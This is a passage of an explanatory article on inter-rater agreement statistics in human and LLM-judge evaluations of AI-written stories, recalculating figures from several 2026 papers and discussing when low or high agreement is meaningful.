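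Krippendorff's alpha can be much lower than Kendall's W for the same scores. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five people score explanations of 30 news claims on four qualities. Alpha was .36 for how misleading the explanations were and .10 to .13 for the other three qualities, but W ranged from .64 to .79. They attribute the difference partly to raters using the scale differently, which lowers alpha but doesn't affect rankings. When they adjusted the scores for scale use, the three lowest alphas rose to between .23 and .30, so scale use explained only part of the difference.

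The chance level of W explains some of the rest. With five raters, a W of .64 corresponds to a mean Spearman correlation of .55. In addition, W here measured agreement on the ranking of the competing methods. If each rater's ranking came from average scores over the 30 claims, averaging would have cancelled out much of the disagreement about single explanations. Raters can agree on which method is best while agreeing poorly on any one explanation, and the same can happen when they compare story systems.

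### Five readers and six stories

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these agreement measures for one small set of scores, and includes the scores. The paper tests a computer measure of narrative tension, in which a language model reads a story up to a certain sentence and guesses the ending 100 times. More wrong guesses are supposed to mean that the story has more tension.

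To compare this with human judgement, five academics in the humanities scored six AI-written stories from 1 to 5 for how well they kept up tension. The stories had blind labels and came in random order. The raters practised on examples first, and the researchers asked them not to consult each other. Here are their scores:

| Story | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
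| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The next table compares the published figures with the results of applying the standard formulas to these scores.

| Measure | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordered data | .926 | .56 |
| ICC(2,5), panel mean | .915 | .915 |
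| ICC(2,1), one rater | .682 | .682 |
| Kendall's W, corrected for ties | .660 | .660 |
| Mean weighted kappa | .650 | .650 |
| Mean Spearman correlation | .573 | .573 |

Most of the differences between the published figures have simple explanations. The variance between stories is 1.18 and the variance from everything else is 0.55. For one rater, the ICC is the variance between stories divided by the total, or 1.18 ÷ 1.73 = .68. Averaging five raters divides the 0.55 by five, to 0.11, which raises the ICC to .91. W is higher than the mean Spearman correlation because W's chance level is .20 and the correlation's is 0. The Spearman correlation is lower than weighted kappa partly because all five raters put Story 2 first, most of them by a wide margin, and ranks don't record the margin.

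The alpha of .926 is much harder to explain. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between individual raters, so it should be near the weighted kappa of .650 rather than the panel figure. With interval differences, alpha and weighted kappa are calculated in almost the same way. The average squared difference is 1.10 between two raters' scores for the same story and 3.16 between any two scores in the table, which gives an alpha of 1 − 1.10 ÷ 3.16 = .65.

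Alpha falls further with the ordered differences that Sui and colleagues say they used. Twelve of the 30 scores are 3s, so the step from 1 to 3 is large, and several disagreements include that step. For example, rater D gave Story 3 a 3 while everyone else gave it a 1. The observed disagreement is then 44% of what chance would give, so alpha is .56.

The published alpha of .926 doesn't follow from the published scores, and the cause is unclear. Mistakenly reporting the reliability of the panel mean wouldn't explain it, because coefficient alpha for these scores is .90 and the Spearman-Brown formula turns .56 into .86. Sui and colleagues also say that leaving out rater D would raise alpha to roughly .96, whereas the formula for alpha gives .68.

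This matters less for their conclusions than it might seem, because they compare the computer measure with the panel's average, and the ICC of .915 for that average is correct. But the main text puts alpha first as evidence that readers agreed, and alpha makes individual readers look far more alike than they were. Weighted kappa was .93 for raters A and B but .26 for raters D and E. Stemler recommends reporting the lowest, middle and highest figures across pairs of raters, which would have shown this spread. The researchers also note that they chose stories to cover a wide range of tension. That range raises the ICC and alpha compared with a more ordinary selection.

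Six stories are too few to show reliably how well the computer measure agrees with the panel. The Spearman correlation between the measure and the panel's average was .657, with a bootstrap interval from −.50 to 1.00. That interval includes everything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a perfect positive one, and Sui and colleagues don't claim significance.

In a second task, three of the five raters judged whether each of 600 predicted endings matched what happened in the story, with two raters per ending. The two raters agreed on 70.5% of the endings. Given how often they said yes and no, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, so kappa was (.705 − .512) ÷ (1 − .512) = .395.

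A language model did the same task, and its kappa against the human verdict was .362. The researchers conclude that the model is practically as good as a fourth human rater. However, they calculated that figure only from the 423 endings on which both people agreed, leaving out 177 that were presumably the hardest, so it isn't comparable with the kappa of .395 between people, which covers all the endings. On that full set, the model's average kappa with an individual person was .257, well below the figure between people.

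### When raters saw different pairs

A study can cover more stories if each rater compares different pairs. Because no two raters then judge the same pair, researchers can't use kappa or alpha to compare them directly. They can still check whether the raters' choices imply similar rankings.

Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, did this with short AI-written replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. For each of three claims they had 130 replies, which make 8,385 possible pairs. Five politics students each received 170 pairs that nobody else saw, and chose the more convincing reply, the more emotional one and the one more likely to be shared. The researchers then took these steps:

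1. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each student's choices, which gave every reply a score for that student.
2. They kept only the replies that all five students had seen, between 89 and 95 per claim.
3. They ranked those replies by each student's scores and calculated W from the five rankings.
4. They shuffled the rankings 500 times to see what W chance would produce.

The average W was .376 for how convincing the replies were, .374 for emotion and .237 for sharing, with an overall average of .329. W was significantly higher than for the shuffled rankings in eight of the nine combinations of claim and question. With five raters the chance level is .20, so the overall W corresponds to a mean Spearman correlation of only .16, and the W for sharing corresponds to .05.

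Kronfeld and colleagues argue that true agreement is probably higher, because each student saw a given reply only two or three times. That is reasonable, since scores from so few comparisons are mostly noise, which lowers measured agreement. But a low W from this design could mean either that the students had different tastes or that they made too few choices.

The researchers also checked whether each student chose consistently. Between 83% and 89% of a student's choices fitted the ranking that those choices implied. Even random choices fit a ranking made from them fairly well when each text appears so rarely, so the researchers shuffled the choices to estimate how much consistency to expect by chance. Consistency was significantly better than chance in 34 of 45 cases.

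The method should work better for story systems because there are fewer of them. With eight systems and 40 pairs per rater, each system appears ten times per rater. The resulting W measures whether raters prefer the same systems, but not whether they would agree on a particular story. A system that wins or loses every comparison needs the same kind of correction as before, because its score would otherwise be infinite.

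A simpler precaution is to give all raters some of the same stories. Stemler suggests an overlap of about 30% when two raters divide the work. With 100 items, each would judge 35 alone and both would judge the other 30. Researchers can then measure agreement directly on the shared items and still cover more stories than either rater could read alone.

### Which measure fits which study

| Design | Measure | Ties | Missing judgements |
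|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters choose the better or best story | Cohen's kappa | Count as another answer | Leave out stories only one rater judged |
| Larger panel chooses the better or best story | Fleiss' kappa | Count as another answer | Needs the same number of raters per item |
| Two raters give scores | Weighted kappa | Equal scores need no special treatment | Leave out stories only one rater scored |
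| Several raters each score some of the stories | Krippendorff's alpha, naming the type of difference | Equal scores need no special treatment | Uses every story with at least two scores |
| Two raters rank the same stories | Spearman's correlation or tau-b | Average ranks, or the tau-b formula | Leave out stories only one rater ranked |
| Whole panel ranks every story in a set | Kendall's W with the mean Spearman correlation | Corrected formula | Needs complete rankings |
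| Whole panel scores every story | ICC for one rater and for the panel mean | Equal scores need no special treatment | Standard formulas need complete scores |
| Raters compare different pairs | Bradley-Terry scores for each rater, then W | Use a version of the model that allows ties | Compares only stories or systems that every rater saw |

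## What high or low agreement shows

### Labels and cut-offs

Researchers often describe an agreement figure with a label such as "moderate". These labels usually come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who divided kappa into bands. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists their labels beside a version that Altman published in 1991.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
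|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to .20 | Slight | Poor |
| .21 to .40 | Fair | Fair |
| .41 to .60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| .61 to .80 | Substantial | Good |
| .81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary and offered them to help discuss one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. The cut-offs of .67 and .80 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which trained coders sort texts into categories defined by a codebook. Researchers can rely on the coding when agreement is above .80, but should draw only tentative conclusions when it is between .67 and .80. Unlike a coder who departs from the codebook, a reader who prefers a different story usually hasn't made a mistake.

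The same level of agreement can have different labels on different scales. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers score stories by early language models and reported an alpha of .71 for the longer stories. They called this moderate because it lies between .67 and .80, but it would be substantial on Landis and Koch's scale.

That .71 also depends on whose scores Guan and colleagues kept. Each worker scored seven stories for a prompt, including one by a person and one the researchers had deliberately damaged. The researchers rejected the whole assignment if the worker gave the human story less than 4 out of 5 or the damaged one more than 2. Someone clicking at random would pass only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the rule excludes most careless workers, but it also excludes anyone who read carefully and thought the human story deserved a 3. The researchers rejected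 39% of assignments for five-sentence stories and 75% for the longer ones, so the remaining scores are a poor guide to how far readers in general would agree.

### A wide range of quality raises agreement

Agreement coefficients rise when the stories differ widely in quality, even if the raters judge no better. Suppose one reader's score for a story typically differs from the average reader's by 1 point. If the stories range from incoherent to publishable, their true quality might have a standard deviation of 2 points. The intraclass correlation for one rater is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = .80. If the stories come from four strong systems and their quality has a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation for the same readers is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = .20.

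Sui and colleagues chose six stories to cover a wide range of tension, and their results show how strong this effect can be. The single-rater intraclass correlation among their five raters was .68, but it drops to −.05 without the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories. The raters agreed on which story was the most tense and, with one exception, on which was the least, but their scores show no agreement on the four in between. Four stories are a very small sample, but most stories in a contest between good systems also fall between such extremes.

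A wide range of quality also makes programs that score texts look more accurate than they are. According to kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, Mathur and colleagues found in 2020 that some of the strong correlations between human judgement and BLEU, a program for scoring translations, came from a few outlying translation systems that were very easy to tell apart.

### Lopsided choices lower kappa

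Kappa falls when one answer dominates, even if raters agree just as often. Suppose that in each of two studies, two raters compare Ash's and Birch's stories for 100 prompts and agree on 70. If each rater picks Ash half the time in the first study and 80% of the time in the second, kappa is 0.40 in the first and about 0.06 in the second.

| | Ash picked 50% of the time | Ash picked 80% of the time |
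|---|---|---|
| Both pick Ash | 35 | 65 |
| Both pick Birch | 35 | 5 |
| They differ | 30 | 30 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | .40 | .06 |

The .06 is correct, but it measures only how much the raters agree, beyond chance, about which prompts suit Birch. In the lopsided study, rater 1 prefers Birch's story for 20 prompts, and rater 2 agrees on only 5 of them, barely more than the 4 expected by chance. The raters do agree that Ash usually writes the better story, which is probably what the researchers wanted to know.

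Kappa depends on how the researchers label the answers. If they replace "Ash" and "Birch" with codes assigned at random for each prompt, each rater will pick each code about half the time, and kappa will be about .40 in both studies. A shared preference for Ash adds to the agreement expected by chance when the labels are system names, but counts as agreement beyond chance when they are random codes.

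Some researchers use statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient, which makes a smaller correction for chance agreement when one answer is very common. Its simplest version gives .56 for the lopsided study and .40 for the even one. No single number describes the lopsided study well, so a report can print four counts instead, showing how often both raters chose Ash, both chose Birch, the first chose Ash and the second Birch, and the first chose Birch and the second Ash.

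### Stories, averages and systems

Readers may disagree about individual stories even when a new panel would give those stories similar average scores. A new panel may put the systems in the same order without reproducing the average for each story. A study therefore needs separate figures for agreement between readers, the reliability of story averages, and the reliability of the system ranking.

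Suppose two raters' scores for single stories correlate at only .20. By the formula for panel reliability, the averages of five raters would correlate at .56 with those of another five, and it would take 16 raters to reach .80. Now suppose that five raters score 50 stories each by Ash and Birch, and that the scores for each system have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the disagreements are unrelated, the difference between the two systems' averages has a standard error of

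√(2 × (0.2 ÷ 50 + 0.8 ÷ 250)) = 0.12

because 0.2 of the variance comes from the stories and 0.8 from the raters. A true gap of half a point would be four times the standard error, so the order of the systems is fairly safe despite the low agreement.

But disagreements are often related. A reader who dislikes Ash's style may dislike it in all 50 stories. If the gap between the two systems' scores varies from reader to reader with a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error for five readers rises to 0.25. Reducing it much further would require more readers, since more stories would hardly change it.

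Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) report figures at all three levels in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*. In their task, a writer rewrites the end of a five-sentence story after one event has changed. For each of 50 stories, three raters read four versions, one by a person and one each by the small models Llama, Olmo and Qwen. The raters didn't know the sources, and the order was random. They judged on three-point scales whether each story was logical, whether its events were connected ("rational") and whether it was as complete as the original. They also marked the stages of the plot, which gave a five-point score for narrativity, or how fully the text has the structure of a story.

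| | Logical | Rational | Complete | Narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for single stories | .18 | .41 | .32 | .38 |
| ICC for the average of three raters | .36 | .67 | .58 | .64 |
| Qwen's average lead over Llama, in points | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Raters who scored Qwen above Llama | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Liu and colleagues describe the agreement as fair to moderate. The raters agreed on logic about 80% of the time, but its score was only .18 because their choices were lopsided, with most of the stories judged logical. When the researchers averaged the ratings, the four sources ranked in the same order on all four criteria, with the human stories first.

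Most of that order looks solid, but the bottom of the order for logic is fragile. Qwen's 50 stories earned 398 points from the three raters and Llama's earned 393. If all three had given one more Llama story a 3 instead of a 1, Llama would have been ahead. The four matching orders also aren't independent evidence, because the same people judged the same stories, and a story that seems illogical will often seem disconnected too. The researchers had picked the 50 stories from 3,000 because the models' versions differed most, which may have made the systems easier to tell apart. All three raters had co-written the paper, and one had also prepared the data, so readers from outside the team might have ordered the sources differently.

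*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* has a clear overall result despite even lower agreement. Three raters scored 50 pairs of stories. In each pair, a model wrote one story from a full set of instructions and the other while receiving the instructions one by one. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from .04 for originality to .23 for craft. The story written from full instructions had the higher average structure score in 35 pairs, the lower in 10, and the same in 5. Its average lead was 0.53 points, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.74.

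The researchers calculated that interval by resampling the story pairs while keeping the same three raters. It therefore estimates what these three people would think of other stories, but doesn't account for how much three other readers might differ from them.

### Does low agreement make a study worthless?

People who dismiss a study because its raters disagreed rely on two premises:

1. When raters disagree about a story, at least one of them has made a mistake.
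2. If many of the single judgements are mistaken, the overall result is unreliable.

Two raters of a story in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* read it carefully but disagreed, because the text allows two readings. In the story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, finds he has forgotten his money, and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One rater called this logically impossible, since a man without money can afford nothing. Another gave full marks, reasoning that Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but still had his everyday cash.

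In a study of computer-generated questions, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) questioned whether higher agreement makes an evaluation more valuable. They argued against this premise more generally in *Agreement is overrated* (2019). They examined 135 papers with human evaluations from ten years of conferences on text generation and found that most of the data failed the usual standards of agreement. They attributed much of this to real variation in how people interpret language.

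The survey doesn't settle whether the standard is reasonable, because studies can fall short of a reasonable standard when their data are bad. Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting correlations alongside agreement, which helps when raters differ only in strictness. It doesn't help in a ranking study, because ranking already removes differences in strictness. If raters rank the stories differently, they either made mistakes or preferred different stories.

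The second premise fails when mistakes are unrelated and the study averages enough of them, as in the example with 50 stories per system. It holds when the study has few prompts, the systems are close in quality, or the researchers want to know about single stories. For example, a magazine choosing one story to print would learn little from a panel's average ratings if another panel's averages would be different.

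### Does high agreement make a ranking right?

The opposite argument is that raters who worked separately would probably not have agreed unless they were responding to the quality of the stories, and that the ranking must therefore be right.

But independent raters can agree because they use the same shortcut. Five people who always picked the longer story would agree on every pair and reach a kappa of 1 without reading the stories. In less obvious ways, agreement can also rise when raters recognise the style of a system they dislike or learn from the same scoring guide. Researchers can test for a shortcut by recalculating agreement on pairs where it can't help, such as stories of nearly equal length.

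Even with the shortcuts ruled out, people can dispute what makes a ranking right. The consensual assessment technique defines creativity by observers' agreement. Under that definition, an expert panel that agrees can't be wrong, and defenders can fairly ask what better test of a story anyone has. But the definition also ties the result to the observers. Two panels can each agree closely and still prefer different stories, and each ranking is then right only about its own kind of reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did, but that doesn't make them a better guide to what general readers enjoy.

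### Reader profiles

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for different kinds of reader using only the readers' judgements. They combined five public collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups by the features each program relied on.

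Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most in one group, which consisted mainly of general readers. In the other, mainly critics and professional writers, the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the handling of emotion mattered more. Marco and colleagues argue that these profiles explain why studies disagree about whether AI writes better than people. They give the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI text for four of the collections:

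| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small, specially trained model | 57.6% |
| Creative writing students | Stories by writing students | 12 models | 23.0% |
| Literary critics and scholars | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Writers, teachers and literary agents | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

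The readers become more expert down the table, but the human-written stories also get better. Business students might have preferred the stories from *The New Yorker* too. The profiles have a similar weakness, because a program can't learn that a reader cares about a feature if it hardly varies among the stories the reader saw. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the story collections they read.

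The creative writing students are the best evidence that the profiles reflect readers, since they all judged stories written to one prompt and still fell into both groups. But each student read only 13 stories, fewer than there were features, so their individual profiles are unreliable. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that trained and general readers want different things, because both kinds of reader judged the same pairs.

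### Telling carelessness from taste

Researchers can separate carelessness from taste by asking raters to judge some story sets again after a week or two, with new codes and a new order. Suppose that on each of two panels, any two raters agree on 60% of story pairs. Raters on the first panel are steady and repeat their own choice for 90% of pairs, while those on the second are erratic and repeat it for only 62%.

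A simple model shows what this means. Each rater has a settled preference for every pair, but reports the opposite with probability *e*. Two answers by the same person match if both are correct or both are slips, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². That equals 90% if *e* is about 5%, and 62% if *e* is about 26%. The share of pairs on which two raters' settled preferences coincide is then

(agreement with each other + agreement with self − 1) ÷ (2 × agreement with self − 1)

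| | Steady panel | Erratic panel |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with each other | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement with self | 90% | 62% |
| Slips per choice | 5% | 26% |
| Settled preferences that coincide | 63% | 92% |

The steady raters want different things from a story, while the erratic raters have much the same taste but report it unreliably. Repeated rankings or better working conditions would make the erratic raters agree more.

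The model is rough. Readers who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, and readers are more likely to slip when two stories are close in quality. A reader may also change an answer because they like both stories equally. This is the more likely explanation if most of the changes involve stories the reader gave similar scores. Carelessness is the probable cause if the reader reverses choices between stories of very different quality and can't answer questions about the plot.

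When no rater has judged the same item twice, researchers can check whether a rater's earlier judgements predict later ones. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, ran a similar check on experts who scored about 300 business ideas generated by language models. Krippendorff's alpha between experts was often close to zero, yet an LLM judge usually came closer to an expert's scores when its examples came from that expert rather than from colleagues. The experts therefore seem to have had steady standards of their own. Some of those standards may differ only in strictness, which could also explain the result because a harsh expert's examples teach the judge to give low scores. Differences in strictness disappear in a ranking.

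Hirota and colleagues also found that experts agreed better on which ideas belonged in the top half. They measured this by dividing the number of ideas in both experts' top halves by the number in at least one. Two halves chosen at random would score .33 on this measure, whereas alpha's chance level is 0. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the change of measure.

Myszkowski and Storme (2019), in *Judge response theory*, build differences between judges into the statistics instead of treating them as random error. Their approach adapts models from educational testing, with judges in place of test questions. In one common form,

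P(judge gives the story at least a certain score) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), *q* is the quality of the story, *b* is the quality at which this judge gives that score half the time, and *a* is how sharply the judge separates good stories from bad. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 2, a story with quality 1 gets the score 88% of the time and one with quality −1 gets it 12% of the time. If *a* is only 0.3, these become 57% and 43%, so that judge's scores have little weight in the model. Researchers can also use the model to choose judges who complement each other, such as a strict judge to help distinguish among the best stories and a lenient one to help distinguish among the worst.

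The usual versions assume a single scale of quality, so a reader with steady but unusual taste gets a low or even negative *a*, much as a careless reader might. Rater 5, who reversed rater 1's order in the five-rater table, would get such a value whether the cause was taste or a misread form, and repeat judgements are still needed to tell which.

### When one combined ranking misleads

Suppose five raters rank four stories A, B, C, D and another five rank them D, B, C, A. The mean ranks are 2.5 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 2.5 for D, so B wins although nobody put it first. Kendall's W is 1 within each group but .10 for all ten raters, the value expected by chance. A researcher who saw only the combined figures would conclude that the raters had no common preferences and that B was the best choice, even though half the raters liked A best and half liked D best.

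Researchers can look for such groups by comparing agreement within and between them. Defining the groups before the study is safest, for instance as regular readers of crime fiction and everyone else. A program that sorts raters into two groups will always return two, even if the rankings are random. To check groups found by a program, researchers can form them using half of the story sets and see whether members still agree more with their own group on the other half.

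If the groups are real, a combined ranking mainly reflects how many people from each group took part. That may be what a company wants if its panel matches its customers and it can offer only one system. Otherwise, a separate ranking for each group is more useful. When disagreement comes mostly from slips, one combined ranking is better, because splitting the panel only makes each ranking noisier.

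### People as the yardstick for LLM judges

Researchers often test an LLM judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, but the result means little without knowing how well people agree with each other. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared an LLM judge with a human reviewer on 30 blinded pairs. The judge matched the reviewer's verdict on overall quality in 40% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of .078. For following instructions, kappa was .544.

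Only one person reviewed each pair, so the low .078 can't show whether another person would have done better. The separate three-rater scores suggest that people might not have agreed much either, though scoring stories is a different task from choosing between them. With only thirty pairs, the 95% range around the 40% is also wide, at roughly 22% to 58%. Having three reviewers judge each pair would have taken 60 more judgements and shown how much people agreed.

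A fair comparison also has to compare people and the LLM judge with the same target. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, scores by Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of .44 with the median of three human raters, while a single human's scores had an average correlation of .40 with the median of the other two. The median of three people is less noisy than the median of two, which favours Gemini. If the medians behave like averages, a fourth human's scores should also have a correlation of about .44 with the median of all three. The result therefore supports the researchers' claim that Gemini is comparable to one of these raters, but not that it is better.

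Agreement on single stories can hide a preference for one source. Liu and colleagues also tested Selene and Prometheus, two smaller models built for judging. The models' scores correlated with the human median at .25 and .30, but neither model ranked the human stories first on logic, connectedness or completeness, although the human raters did. Researchers therefore need to compare how the sources rank as well as the scores for single stories.

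In August 2026, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reported that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge, scored AI stories significantly higher than human ones on all eleven aspects of creativity, while blind human raters did so on only two. The average scores differed less than these counts suggest, because people also rated the AI stories slightly higher on every aspect except surprise. For overall creativity, AI stories scored 0.11 points higher than human ones with people and 0.10 points higher with Llama. Only the difference in Llama's scores was significant, because it gave almost every story full marks and its scores hardly varied.

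On most aspects, though, Llama favoured the AI stories much more than people did. The AI stories' lead for novelty was 0.70 points in Llama's ratings and 0.15 in people's. Their lead was larger in Llama's ratings on nine of the eleven aspects, even though AI stories at the top of the scale could not score any higher.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* is weaker evidence about single stories. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and noise in those ratings would have lowered their correlation with Llama's scores. The comparison between sources averages over 100 stories of each kind, so this noise affects it less. But the human and AI stories came from different prompts, and 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers who could read the human stories in a translation by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The translation may have hidden some of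 the differences between human and AI writing. Newer LLM judges may behave differently from Llama 3.3.

People can agree on a quality that an LLM judge fails to assess, so the judge's failure doesn't show that the quality is just a matter of opinion. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts for a concept and another work out the concept from the labels. Models struggled with concepts such as comic voice, which depend on identity and social groups. People still showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to convey.
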